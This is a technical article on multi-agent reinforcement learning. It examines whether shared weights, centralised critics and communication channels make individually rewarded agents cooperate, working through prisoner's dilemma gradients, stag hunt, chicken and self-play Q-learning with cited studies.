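# Shared weights, shared critics and communication channels as sources of cooperation in multi-agent reinforcement learning

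## Can an architecture make agents cooperate? Background and a test

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action and collects a numerical reward. An agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually a neural network that gives a probability for each available action. Training changes the network's weights so that the agent collects more reward over time, with a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

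Designers rarely keep agents fully separate. They may let several agents share one set of policy weights, train them with a critic network that receives every agent's observations, give them a channel for messages, or pass their observations through shared layers. Agents built this way often work well together, but the reason is less clear. The architecture might produce cooperation even when each agent could gain at another's expense. Or the agents might already have been earning the same reward, in which case the architecture only helped them coordinate.

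The choice of benchmarks makes these two explanations easy to confuse. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), which introduces a test platform for agents with partly conflicting interests, notes that most benchmarks in the field have been either fully cooperative or strictly competitive. In the cooperative ones, what is best for the group is also best for each agent, so good teamwork doesn't show how the same agents would behave if they could gain by not cooperating.

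### How an agent learns

The action value Q(s, a) is the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Policy-gradient methods use it to decide which way to move the policy's weights, θ. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, give the standard expression:

∇J(θ) = E[ Q(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s) ]

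Here J(θ) is the expected total reward, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy gives action a, and E is an average over the states and actions that the policy produces. In practice the agent samples an action, estimates how much reward tends to follow it, and shifts the weights to make that action more likely in proportion to the estimate.

Since the true action value is unknown, many algorithms learn an approximation. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, called actor-critic, in which a learned estimate of action values (the critic) is used to train the policy (the actor). In some versions, including the one used in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018), the critic predicts the value of a state instead. That algorithm adds up the rewards from the next k steps,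 adds the critic's prediction for the state reached after them, and subtracts its prediction for the starting state. If the result is positive, the outcome was better than predicted, and the update makes the action more likely. Using a prediction in place of rewards not yet observed is called bootstrapping.

A critic only estimates the reward signal the designer gives it, so a critic trained on one agent's payoff pushes the policy towards a different goal than one trained on the whole group's payoff, even if both have the same architecture.

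### Shared and conflicting interests

Du and colleagues sort multi-agent problems by their rewards. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, each agent has its own reward, and the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

"Cooperative" therefore describes the problem here, not how well the agents behave. Amato (2024) states in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* that the shared reward function makes a problem cooperative. An agent that does badly in such a game has made a mistake rather than exploited another agent. The hard part is credit assignment, because a single team reward does not show which agent's action earned it.

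The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game in which one agent can gain by exploiting the other. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The payoffs below are those Robert Axelrod used in his computer tournaments, and *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) calls them the "conventional values". Each cell gives agent A's payoff first.

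| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both defect and get 1 each, though they would get 3 each if both cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome where neither agent can gain by changing its own choice alone.

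A learning agent's policy is a probability, so it helps to write the payoff that way. Suppose A cooperates with probability p and B with probability q. With these payoffs, the general formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) gives A an expected payoff of

1 − p + 4q − pq

Moving p from 0 to 1 lowers A's payoff by one point if B is certain to defect and by two points if B is certain to cooperate. Moving q from 0 to 1 raises A's payoff by three or four points, but B controls q. In a single round, two separate learners that each adjust their policies to increase their own reward will therefore both drift towards defection. To change this without altering the payoffs, an architecture has to link p and q or change what each agent's update takes into account.

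### Dilemmas that take time

Cooperation is a single move in the matrix game, but in most situations of interest it is a long course of behaviour that an agent must first learn. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) extended the social dilemma to such cases. It defines a sequential social dilemma as a game with many states, together with two non-overlapping sets of policies, one labelled cooperative and the other defecting.

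The labels come from measured behaviour. In their game Gathering, two players collect apples and can fire a beam that removes the other player for a while, and heavy use of the beam counts as defection. The researchers then matched policies from the two sets against each other and entered the average payoffs in a two-by-two table. Call the payoff R when both cooperate, P when both defect, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. The game is a sequential social dilemma if the table satisfies these conditions for at least some states:

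- R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
- R > S: mutual cooperation beats being exploited.
- 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting or being exploited.
- Greed, T > R, or fear, P > S, or both.

Greed and fear here are names for inequalities between rewards, not descriptions of an agent's inner life. Greed means that defecting against a cooperator yields a higher reward than cooperating with one. Fear means that defecting against a defector yields a higher reward than cooperating with one. Both inequalities hold in the prisoner's dilemma.

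A two-by-two table cannot describe larger groups, so Hughes and colleagues compared what one agent earns by cooperating and by defecting as the number of other cooperators changes. C(k) and D(k) are these two payoffs when k of the other N − 1 agents cooperate. Mutual cooperation must beat mutual defection, C(N − 1) > D(0), and it must beat being the only cooperator, C(N − 1) > C(0), but they dropped the condition on 2R. Fear means that D(k) > C(k) when k is small, and greed means that D(k) > C(k) when k is large.

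Their two games have become standard examples. In Clean Up, agents earn reward by picking apples, but the apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply, which earns no direct reward. In Commons Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovers. Each agent gains immediately by picking quickly, but the group does better if everyone holds back. Hughes and colleagues found that ordinary actor-critic agents, each trained on its own reward, failed to reach good outcomes in either game, and this is the baseline an architecture would have to improve on.

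Clean Up is a harder test of an architecture than Commons Harvest, judging by the payoffs that Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured in *SocialJax*, which built fast versions of both games. Their Commons Harvest games exhibit fear, meaning that an agent does better by defecting if some others defect, but by cooperating if all the others cooperate. A group that reaches full cooperation there has little reason to leave it, so an architecture might succeed just by helping the agents reach it together. Their Clean Up exhibits greed. Apples grow only if at least three agents clean, and once enough are cleaning, another agent gains by staying among the apples, so the temptation to defect remains after the group has learned to cooperate.

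### Four structural choices

Shared weights and centralised critics both fall under centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE), in which training may use information from all agents while each agent acts on its own observation. Amato notes that CTDE fits the fully cooperative case most naturally, though designers can also apply it to mixed-motive games.

**Shared policy weights.** Under parameter sharing, several agents use and update one network, each feeding it its own observation. Copies tend to behave alike, which is one reason to expect cooperation. If both players were certain to make the same move, the payoffs of 5 and 0 would be impossible, and they would get 3 each by cooperating or 1 each by defecting. Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation on much the same ground and called the idea "superrationality". But copies can act differently if their observations differ,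 or even if their observations match, because they draw their actions separately.

Shared weights can also lead to cooperation through the training update. The update may credit an agent's reward only to that agent's own actions, holding the others' behaviour fixed (the own-action gradient), or to the actions of every agent that uses the weights (the total gradient). In the prisoner's dilemma, these two gradients point in opposite directions.

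A **centralised critic** receives every agent's observations or actions during training. A **shared critic** is one network that makes predictions for several agents. Guo and colleagues say the centralised critic in MAPPO, a widely used algorithm, helps "incentivize" prosocial behaviour. It could plausibly help with the part of a dilemma that comes from short-sightedness, because a better-informed critic might learn that overharvesting today lowers the same agent's reward tomorrow. The critic would not help where defection is the better choice for the agent, as in the one-round prisoner's dilemma, unless it also predicts other agents' rewards.

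**Message channels.** Agents that can communicate might agree on a plan. If their messages are cheap talk, meaning that they bind no one and do not directly affect the payoffs, an agent can promise to cooperate and then defect for a payoff of 5. Cheap talk looks more promising when the obstacle is fear and an agent would cooperate if it expected the others to. With a differentiable channel, the receiver's gradient flows back into the sender during training, so the receiver's reward helps shape what the sender transmits.

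**Common representations.** Agents may share an encoder, the layers that turn raw observations into internal features, or they may learn to predict one another. The link to cooperation is less direct here. An agent that represents another's situation in the same terms as its own might respond to both in similar ways, but it might equally use its better understanding of the other agent to exploit it.

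### The test

The test for each of these choices is to change only the architecture, keep every agent's individual reward the same, and measure whether cooperation rises. If it does, the result is implicit prosociality, meaning cooperation that comes from how the agents are built or trained together.

A system that also pools rewards fails the test, even if its agents cooperate, because pooling changes the game. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma receives the sum of both payoffs. Against a cooperator, cooperating now yields 6 and defecting yields 5. Against a defector, cooperating yields 5 and defecting yields 2. Cooperation is better in both cases, so there is no longer a dilemma. Agents with no shared parts would have the same reason to cooperate.

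Partial pooling can do this too. In reward exchange, each agent keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest among the others. With two players and the payoffs above, cooperating with a cooperator yields 3 and defecting yields 5s, so cooperating yields more when s is below 0.6. Against a defector, it yields more when s is below 0.8. An agent that gives away more than 40 per cent of its reward therefore has no motive to defect.

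The learning algorithm can also introduce pooling. Value decomposition networks (VDN), for example, give each agent its own action values but train them so that their sum predicts the team's value, which the algorithm then maximises. Such a system differs from independent learners with individual rewards in both architecture and objective, so if it cooperates more, the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two. Guo and colleagues come closer to the design needed for the test by training individually rewarded agents both with and without shared weights.

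Leibo and colleagues changed only the size of the agents' networks and found that larger networks led to more defection in Gathering but less in Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves can hunt together or alone. In their explanation, the harder skill to learn is aiming the beam in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack. So architecture can change how much agents cooperate even when rewards stay the same, but some agents may look cooperative only because they have not yet learned to defect. Longer training would help to identify them.

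The measure of cooperation also matters. Guo and colleagues count cleaned water tiles in Clean Up and apples left standing in Commons Harvest, alongside the total reward. The apple count can be misleading on its own, since agents that pick nothing score very well on it.

Finally, agents that learn to cooperate while training together may not cooperate with agents from outside the group. A policy that always cooperates earns 3 a round against its own copy and 0 against a defector, which earns 5. If the policy has trained only with copies of itself, it has never lost reward to a defector by cooperating. Du and colleagues argue that an agent robust to new partners must reciprocate with like-minded ones, resist exploitation by the rest, and adapt to unfamiliar conventions. An agent that shares weights with its training partners gets little practice at any of this, because they change whenever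 it does. An experiment with co-trained partners can show that they cooperate with each other, but testing whether they would cooperate with others requires pairing them with agents from outside the group.

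## Shared policy weights under individual rewards

If two agents in the prisoner's dilemma share one set of policy weights and receive the same observation, they always have the same probability of cooperating. This does not guarantee cooperation, because training changes that probability in small steps, and the direction of each step depends on whether the update accounts for the other agent's probability changing too.

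### Two gradients from one payoff

A's expected payoff, with the numbers used in the previous section, is

J(p, q) = 1 − p + 4q − pq

With q held fixed, the own-action gradient is −1 − q, or −1 − p when both agents cooperate with the same probability p. This is negative for every p from 0 to 1, so training lowers p until both agents always defect.

For the total gradient, both probabilities move together. Setting q = p before differentiating gives J(p, p) = 1 + 3p − p², which has slope 3 − 2p. This slope is at least 1 for p between 0 and 1, so training raises p until both agents always cooperate.

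The two gradients differ by 4 − p, which is the effect of B's cooperation on A's payoff. At p = 0.5, if A alone raises its probability of cooperating by 0.01, it loses about 0.015 points, and the own-action gradient includes only this loss. If B alone raises its probability by the same amount, A gains about 0.035. If both do, A gains about 0.02.

A neural network usually passes its output through a function that keeps p between 0 and 1. The common logistic function multiplies both gradients by p(1 − p), so learning slows when p is near 0 or 1, but neither gradient changes direction.

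### Which gradient standard training follows

A learning algorithm has no formula for J, so it estimates the gradient from games that the agents play. The two estimates differ in which reward multiplies which log-probability:

```
play one game, with both agents acting from weights θ
R_A, R_B       = total reward of agent A, total reward of agent B
logp_A, logp_B = summed log-probabilities of A's actions, of B's actions

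own-action update:
    θ ← θ + α ∇θ [ R_A · logp_A  +  R_B · logp_B ]

total update:
    θ ← θ + α ∇θ [ R_A · (logp_A + logp_B)  +  R_B · (logp_A + logp_B) ]
```

Here α is the step size. The own-action update pairs each agent's reward with that agent's own actions. The total update also pairs A's reward with B's actions and B's reward with A's actions. Both updates use the same network, payoffs and games played.

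Standard parameter sharing uses the own-action update. It collects every agent's experience and treats each agent's as a separate sequence of observations, actions and that agent's own rewards. In *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020) proved that, on average, this update is the same as putting all agents on the current policy, picking one at random, and taking a step that improves that agent's reward while the others' policies stay fixed. *Towards Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning driven Over-The-Counter Market Simulations* (2022) restates the result and makes explicit that all the agents then switch to the new policy.

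In the prisoner's dilemma, this procedure makes both agents worse off at every step. When both cooperate with probability p = 0.5, each expects 2.25 points. An agent that alone lowered p to 0.4 would expect 2.40, so the update lowers p. Because the agents share weights, p falls to 0.4 for both, and each now expects 2.04. Lowering p further would again raise one agent's expected score if the other's p stayed at 0.4, so the next update moves both agents closer to defection.

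Vadori and colleagues call the end point of such training a shared equilibrium, which is a policy from which a randomly chosen agent cannot gain by switching while all the others keep it. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, the only shared equilibrium is to always defect. They also proved that training reaches an approximate shared equilibrium in a finite number of steps if each step brings more than some minimum gain and the game has a property they call extended transitivity. A game has this property if there is a bounded score for policies that rises by at least some minimum amount whenever a new policy does noticeably better against the current one than the current one does against itself. They describe the score as the "skill" that the agents are learning. The prisoner's dilemma has this property, and 1 − p can serve as the score, so the skill in this case is defecting.

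This is a mathematical result, and the paper's experiments used a simulated market with 5 to 10 merchants rather than a social dilemma. Still, it predicts that in benchmarks comparing shared with separate weights, sharing alone should not remove the incentive to defect when rewards are individual.

### Stag hunt and chicken

The prisoner's dilemma combines greed and fear, in the sense defined earlier. Two other standard games separate them.

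In the stag hunt, two hunters each choose stag or hare. They get 4 each if both choose stag, a hunter who chooses stag alone gets 0, and a hunter who chooses hare always gets 3. A hunter might choose hare out of fear but not out of greed, since nobody gains by abandoning a partner who hunts stag. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to yield or hold course. They get 3 each if both yield and 0 each if both hold. If only one holds, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. A driver might hold out of greed but not out of fear, because yielding is the better reply to a driver who holds.

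| Game | p is the probability of | J(p, q) | Own-action gradient at q = p | Total gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | cooperating | 1 − p + 4q − pq | −1 − p | 3 − 2p |
| Stag hunt | choosing stag | 3 − 3p + 4pq | 4p − 3 | 8p − 3 |
| Chicken | yielding | p + 5q − 3pq | 1 − 3p | 6 − 6p |

In the stag hunt, the own-action gradient leads to stag only if p begins above 0.75, since an agent gains by choosing stag only if its partner does so more than three quarters of the time. Under the total gradient, p needs to begin above only 0.375. An untrained network with two actions often starts near 0.5, so it would end at hare under the own-action gradient and at stag under the total gradient. Below 0.375, the total gradient also leads to hare, even though the payoff is highest when both agents always choose stag, because a small joint move towards stag mostly produces more hunters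 who go after the stag alone, which lowers the payoff.

Sharing weights doesn't lower the 0.75 threshold. Two separate learners that take equally small steps learn to choose stag if their starting probabilities of choosing it average above 0.75. Agents that share weights have the same starting probability, which must also be above 0.75.

In chicken, sharing weights can make the outcome worse. The own-action gradient is positive below p = 1/3 and negative above it, so the shared policy settles at 1/3. Each agent then earns 5/3 on average. In four games out of nine, both agents hold course and get nothing. If one agent always held and the other always yielded, they would earn 5 and 1, an average of 3, but two agents with the same probability cannot reliably split the roles this way.

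Agents with separate weights can learn to play different actions. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) analyses agents that each follow the gradient of their own reward with their own policy parameters. The paper shows that, for a class of games that includes this version of chicken, an equilibrium in which every action has a positive probability is a saddle point. The equilibrium at 1/3 is stable if both agents' probabilities move by the same amount in the same direction, but any difference between the agents grows, so one drifts towards holding and the other towards yielding. Sharing weights removes these differences, so training stops at the saddle point.

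Chicken also lacks extended transitivity. Always yielding and always holding are each the better reply to the other, so no score can increase both from yielding to holding and from holding to yielding. The convergence theorem therefore doesn't cover Chicken. Small gradient steps still settle at 1/3, but very large ones could jump back and forth.

Under the total gradient, both agents learn to yield and earn 3 each. This equals the average reward in the asymmetric outcomes only because of the payoffs chosen. If an agent that held alone received 7, the asymmetric outcomes would average 4 per agent, and no single probability of holding, shared by both agents, could match that.

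The same limitation appears when agents have no conflict. *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies the XOR game, in which agents earn a common reward by choosing different actions. It proves that one shared policy cannot learn the best solution, while separate policies trained by policy gradient can. With two agents and two actions, a shared policy does best by choosing each action with probability 0.5, so the agents choose differently only half the time.

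### Telling the agents apart

A common remedy is to add each agent's index to its observation. The agents still share one network, but it can produce p_A when the index is A and p_B when the index is B. Vadori and colleagues generalise this by letting the policy depend on an agent's type, such as a merchant's tolerance for holding stock. They compare it to submitting one chess program before a coin toss decides who plays white, so the program has to play well with either colour.

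If the network is flexible enough to set p_A and p_B independently, the own-action update works much as it does for separate learners. In chicken, the agents can leave the point at 1/3 and settle into different roles. They can also solve the XOR game. In practice the agents still share most of their weights, so learning from A's experience may also shift B's behaviour.

Adding an agent index to the input lets agents with shared weights behave differently, but it gives neither agent a reason to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. With the index, A's own-action gradient is −1 − p_B, which is negative whatever B does.

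Different observations can have the same effect as an agent index. In Clean Up, an agent at the river and an agent in the orchard see different things, so one shared policy can have the first clean while the second picks apples. Under the own-action update, though, the policy will learn to clean only if the cleaner's own later reward makes up for the time spent cleaning.

### Playing the game repeatedly

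Repetition can give agents a reason to cooperate, because an agent that remembers the last round can respond to what its partner did. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma lasts 20 rounds on average. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies its partner's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players earn 60 points each. A player who always defects gets 24 against tit-for-tat and 20 against another defector, while tit-for-tat gets 19 against a defector. If these were the only two strategies, an agent would do better with tit-for-tat as long as its partner chose it more than one time in 37, so cooperation looks easy to reach by this calculation.

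Policy-gradient learners adjust the probability of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round, rather than choosing between complete strategies. An untrained policy may start with roughly the same probability after every outcome. If a partner cooperates equally often whatever happened before, defecting doesn't reduce its future cooperation, so the own-action gradient points towards defection after every outcome. Cooperating increases a learner's return only once the partner has learned to reciprocate, and the initial updates don't push the policy towards reciprocity.

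Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, tested this with settings that favoured cooperation. Each policy saw only the two actions from the previous round, and started each game with the observation that would normally follow mutual cooperation. The game had a 0.05 probability of ending after each round. Each player received a reward of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. They varied the reward for exploiting a cooperator, and the cooperator lost a matching amount. People discover cooperative strategies in experiments with similar parameters. The policies could also represent tit-for-tat and two other strategies that sustain cooperation.

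In one experiment, agents trained by policy gradient cooperated robustly only when cooperation was the dominant strategy, which means the game was no longer a social dilemma. (The paper describes this condition as w < 0 in the text, where w sets the temptation to defect, but as a temptation payoff of 0.5 in the figure caption.) Lerer and Peysakhovich attribute the result to far more starting points leading to constant defection than to conditional cooperation. They refer to "pairwise learning" and do not state that the two players shared weights, so the experiment is direct evidence about own-action policy gradients and only indirect evidence about sharing. Value-based learners, which estimate the value of each action and choose the best, by contrast reach cooperation in some versions of this game.

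Lerer and Peysakhovich found the same pattern in a larger game called Coins. Two players move around a grid and earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but taking a coin of the other player's colour costs that player 2 points. In 100 training runs with individual rewards, agents learned to take every coin. Agents trained on the sum of both rewards took only coins of their own colour. When paired with their own kind, the individually rewarded agents scored 2 points on average and the agents trained on the sum scored 68.

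Those small networks began with no knowledge. A language model has already learned from many examples of human behaviour, including cooperation, so training it on individual rewards might have a different result. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, tested several open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each model played against its own latest version, so both players used the same weights. They trained the models with a form of GRPO, a policy-gradient method that compares each sampled game with the average of a group, and credited each player's reward to that player's own actions.

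The models played three games: a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the actions renamed A and B, a negotiation over items with public values, and a negotiation over coins with private information and messages between players. All the models ended up with greedy strategies in all three. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's rewards started above the level of mutual defection and drifted down to it, so the models lost their initial tendency to cooperate during training even though each was playing against itself. This is the most direct evidence here for the derivation above, since the setup combines shared weights, individual rewards and the own-action update.

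### Training on the total gradient

*Best Response Shaping* (Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues, 2024) uses the total gradient as one part of an algorithm meant to produce agents that cooperate with willing partners and retaliate against defectors. The algorithm trains each agent against a second network, the "detective", which learns to get the highest possible reward against that agent. This teaches the agent to make defection unprofitable for its opponent. But an agent trained only this way can exploit the detective's tolerance of some unfair treatment, and it may never learn to cooperate with a copy of itself.

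To correct this, Aghajohari and colleagues added a self-play step in which the agent plays a copy with identical weights. The update multiplies the first player's reward by the gradient of both players' log-probabilities and doesn't use the second player's reward. They proved that in a symmetric game, where both players have the same rules and payoffs, this update still points in the same direction as training on the sum of the two rewards.

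The proof uses the fact that the players are interchangeable. Since both have the same policy, swapping their roles in any course of play gives an equally likely one in which the first player gets the reward that the second had before. The two players therefore have the same expected reward, which is half the expected sum. Any change to the shared weights that raises the first player's expected reward must also raise the expected sum.

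If the game is also zero-sum, the two rewards always add up to zero, so the total gradient is zero. A chess program that was assigned its colour at random and trained only on the total gradient would learn nothing, because no change to its weights could make it beat itself on average. The total gradient responds only to gains that both copies can have at once. The own-action gradient doesn't have this problem, because it compares a slightly changed player with an unchanged opponent.

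Aghajohari and colleagues then removed the self-play step to see what it contributed. In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with self-play learned tit-for-tat, which opens with cooperation, while agents trained without it defected in the first round and copied their partner after that. Two copies of an agent trained without self-play therefore defect against each other in every round.

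They ran a similar comparison in a version of Coins on a three-by-three board. Agents trained with the self-play step earned 0.33 when paired with themselves, close to the 0.34 that two unconditional cooperators earned. Agents trained without it failed to cooperate with themselves and exploited opponents that always cooperated. This comparison isolates the effect of the self-play step less well than the one in the prisoner's dilemma, because the agents trained with and without the step also differed in learning rate and in the number of past agents kept for training the detective. Both experiments used the detective throughout, so neither measures the effect of the total gradient alone.

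An agent trained on the total gradient alone would have little reason to retaliate, because it only plays against copies of itself, and once the copies always cooperate there are no defections to respond to. Expanding the brackets in the pseudocode shows that the total update equals the own-action update with each agent's reward replaced by R_A + R_B. A shared policy trained on summed rewards therefore follows the total gradient, so Piche and colleagues' results for summed rewards show what can happen to such an agent. The table gives the average reward per round in their coin negotiation with messages.

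| Training | Paired with its own kind | Paired with an individually rewarded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Individual rewards | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Summed rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 |

The agents trained on summed rewards did best with each other but lost badly to individually rewarded agents, which earned 50.6 against them. Lerer and Peysakhovich found the same in Coins, where an agent trained on summed rewards scored −56 while its individually rewarded opponent scored 109.

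Advantage Alignment, the method in the last row, does better against such opponents by making the credit between agents conditional. Like the total update, it includes a term that multiplies B's outcome by the log-probability of A's action, but it also multiplies this term by how well A has recently done compared with expectations. The update favours actions that help B if A has done better than expected, but the sign flips if A has done worse, so the update then favours actions that hurt B. In the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues recorded an average reward of 2.96 with this term and 1.0 without it. The method isn't fully reliable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs with a model from another family, Olmo, broke down.

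Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, studied learning-aware agents, which observe a partner over many games while it learns and can therefore take into account how their own behaviour will change it. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with exactly calculated gradients, groups made up only of learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection, while groups that also contained ordinary learners reached cooperation. The learning-aware agents could influence the ordinary learners, which drew them away from constant defection, and meeting other learning-aware agents then discouraged them from extorting their partners. The study did not test shared weights, but the result is a reason not to assume that agents cooperate more easily if they are all alike.

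### Is the total gradient architecture or a changed objective?

The total gradient produces cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma without changing either agent's payoff. One could dispute whether this counts as an effect of the architecture.

There is a good case that following the total gradient still counts as optimising an individual reward. Agents with shared weights change together, so the total gradient describes what happens to an agent's reward when training changes those weights. On this view, the own-action gradient is wrong because it treats the partner's policy as fixed when that policy will also change. The self-play step in *Best Response Shaping* uses only one player's reward. A designer could also follow the total gradient by accident. Suppose they changed the shared weights slightly at random, let the two copies play each other, and kept the changes that raised A's score.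 On average, p would move towards cooperation, even if the designer never looked at B's score. This method depends on sharing, since with separate weights a change to A's network would not change B's behaviour.

The opposing view is that if an update has the same effect as summing the agents' rewards, it seems odd to say that they are still learning from individual rewards. Aghajohari and colleagues themselves call their step "Self-Play with reward sharing". Shared weights also aren't necessary for this result. As in the earlier example of pooled payoffs, agents with separate networks that each train on R_A + R_B have the same incentive to cooperate.

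The two views differ in an asymmetric game. Suppose agent A can give up 1 point so that agent B gains 2, and B has no choice to make. The agents share a network that receives each agent's index, and A is always the giver. If the update credits only A's reward to everyone's actions, A learns to keep its point, because giving always lowers A's reward. If the update also includes B's reward, as the full total update does, A learns to give. Sharing weights does not align their interests here, and A gives only because the update counts B's gain. If the roles were random and the network received no index, each agent would be the giver half the time. Giving would then earn each agent half a point per game on average, and the agents would learn to give from either reward alone.

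The case for attributing cooperation to architecture is strongest when the agents are interchangeable and cannot take up different roles. Even then, the architecture doesn't produce cooperation by itself. The same shared network with the same individual rewards learns to defect under the own-action update, which standard parameter sharing uses and which credits each agent's reward only to its own actions. A paper that claims shared weights made agents cooperate therefore needs to specify how its training code assigned credit. If the code credited each agent's reward to the other agents' actions, the experiment changed the credit assignment as well as the architecture.

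## Shared action-value networks in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two Q-learning agents that share one table of action values can learn to cooperate, even though Q-learning credits each agent's reward only to that agent's own actions. The policy-gradient training that led agents with shared weights to defect assigns credit in the same way.

Policy-gradient methods and Q-learning learn from different data. Under a policy-gradient method, each agent samples its action independently, so in some rounds one agent cooperates while the other defects. These rounds show that defecting yields a higher payoff. A Q-learner estimates the action values directly and mostly plays the action with the highest estimate (the greedy action). Two agents that share a table of these values and face the same state have the same greedy action. When one switches from defection to cooperation, so does the other, and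 both get the payoff for mutual cooperation. Unless the agents sometimes act at random, their data never include a round in which only one of them cooperates.

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, proved that self-play Q-learning can take a pair of agents from constant defection to lasting cooperation. They call this cooperation collusion because they were interested in pricing algorithms, which might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between the firms that use them.

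### Three solutions to one equation

Each agent in their model remembers one round, so there are four possible states: CC, CD, DC and DD, with the agent's own action first. The table has an entry for each action in each state. After every round, the algorithm updates the entry for the first agent's action:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the first agent's reward, s′ is the outcome of the round just played, γ is the discount and α is the step size. The maximum is over the next action a′. The update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The second agent uses the same table but lists its own action first, so the first agent's CD is the second agent's DC.

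On average, the table stops changing when every entry satisfies the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r(a, b) + γ max Q((a, b), a′) ]

The average is over the partner's action b. For a single agent in an unchanging environment, this equation has only one solution. In self-play, b also comes from Q, so a change to the table changes the partner's behaviour, and several different tables can each be correct about a partner that uses them. Bertrand and colleagues list three policies that solve the equation:

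| Policy | After CC | After DD | After CD or DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | D | D | D |
| Grim trigger | C | D | D |
| Pavlov | C | C | D |

Pavlov, also known as win-stay, lose-shift, cooperates if both agents made the same move in the last round. Two grim-trigger agents can keep cooperating, but if they start from mutual defection, they keep defecting.

The paper's main examples use payoffs of 3.6 each for mutual cooperation, 2 each for mutual defection, 3.8 for defecting against a cooperator and 1.8 for cooperating with a defector, with γ = 0.6. Permanent cooperation is then worth 3.6 / (1 − 0.6) = 9. If a Pavlov agent defects once, it gains 0.2 in that round. Both agents defect in the next round, which lowers its payoff by 1.6, or 0.96 after discounting, and then they cooperate again. Defecting once is therefore worth 8.24, 0.76 less than cooperating.

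Without exploration, Pavlov solves the equation only if γ is above (T − R) / (R − P). This threshold is 0.125 here. For the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used in earlier sections, it is 1, so no discount below 1 meets the condition.

Tit-for-tat is not a solution. If an agent has just cooperated while its tit-for-tat partner defected, the partner will cooperate next, so the agent can restore mutual cooperation by cooperating again, which is worth 9. If the agent also follows tit-for-tat, the two take turns exploiting each other, which is worth about 7.6.

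### A route out of mutual defection

The first theorem covers agents that never explore. They begin in state DD with a table that favours defection in every state, and the starting values must satisfy four conditions:

- Q(DD, C) > P / (1 − γ). The right-hand side is the value of permanent mutual defection, 5 in this example.
- Q(DD, C) < (P + γR) / (1 − γ²) < Q(CC, C). The middle term is the value of alternating between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, starting with defection. Here it is 6.5.
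- Q(DD, D) < Q(CC, C).
- Q(CC, C) < R / (1 − γ), the value of permanent cooperation, 9 here.

Suppose that Q(DD, D) = 6.5, Q(DD, C) = 6, Q(CC, D) = 7.5 and Q(CC, C) = 7. These values meet all four conditions. With a step size of 0.5, larger than the paper's 0.1 so that the example is short, play goes as follows:

| Round | Previous outcome | Both agents play | Entry updated | Old value | New value |
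|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DD | D | Q(DD, D) | 6.50 | 6.20 |
| 2 | DD | D | Q(DD, D) | 6.20 | 5.96 |
| 3 | DD | C | Q(DD, C) | 6.00 | 7.05 |
| 4 | CC | D | Q(CC, D) | 7.50 | 6.87 |
| 5 | DD | C | Q(DD, C) | 7.05 | 7.43 |
| 6 | CC | C | Q(CC, C) | 7.00 | 7.40 |
| 7 | CC | C | Q(CC, C) | 7.40 | 7.72 |

In round 1, for example, the new value is halfway between 6.5 and 5.9 (2 + 0.6 × 6.5). Mutual defection is worth less than its estimate in the table, so Q(DD, D) falls below 6 after two rounds and both agents cooperate in round 3. In round 4 they defect again, because defection still has the higher estimate after CC. They get only 2 each, so that estimate drops below 7 and they cooperate in every round from round 5. Q(CC, C) then rises towards 9.

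This calculation doesn't use the payoffs 3.8 and 1.8, because the agents always make the same move. The four conditions don't include them either. The same steps would therefore lead to cooperation with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, even though either agent could then gain by deviating from Pavlov.

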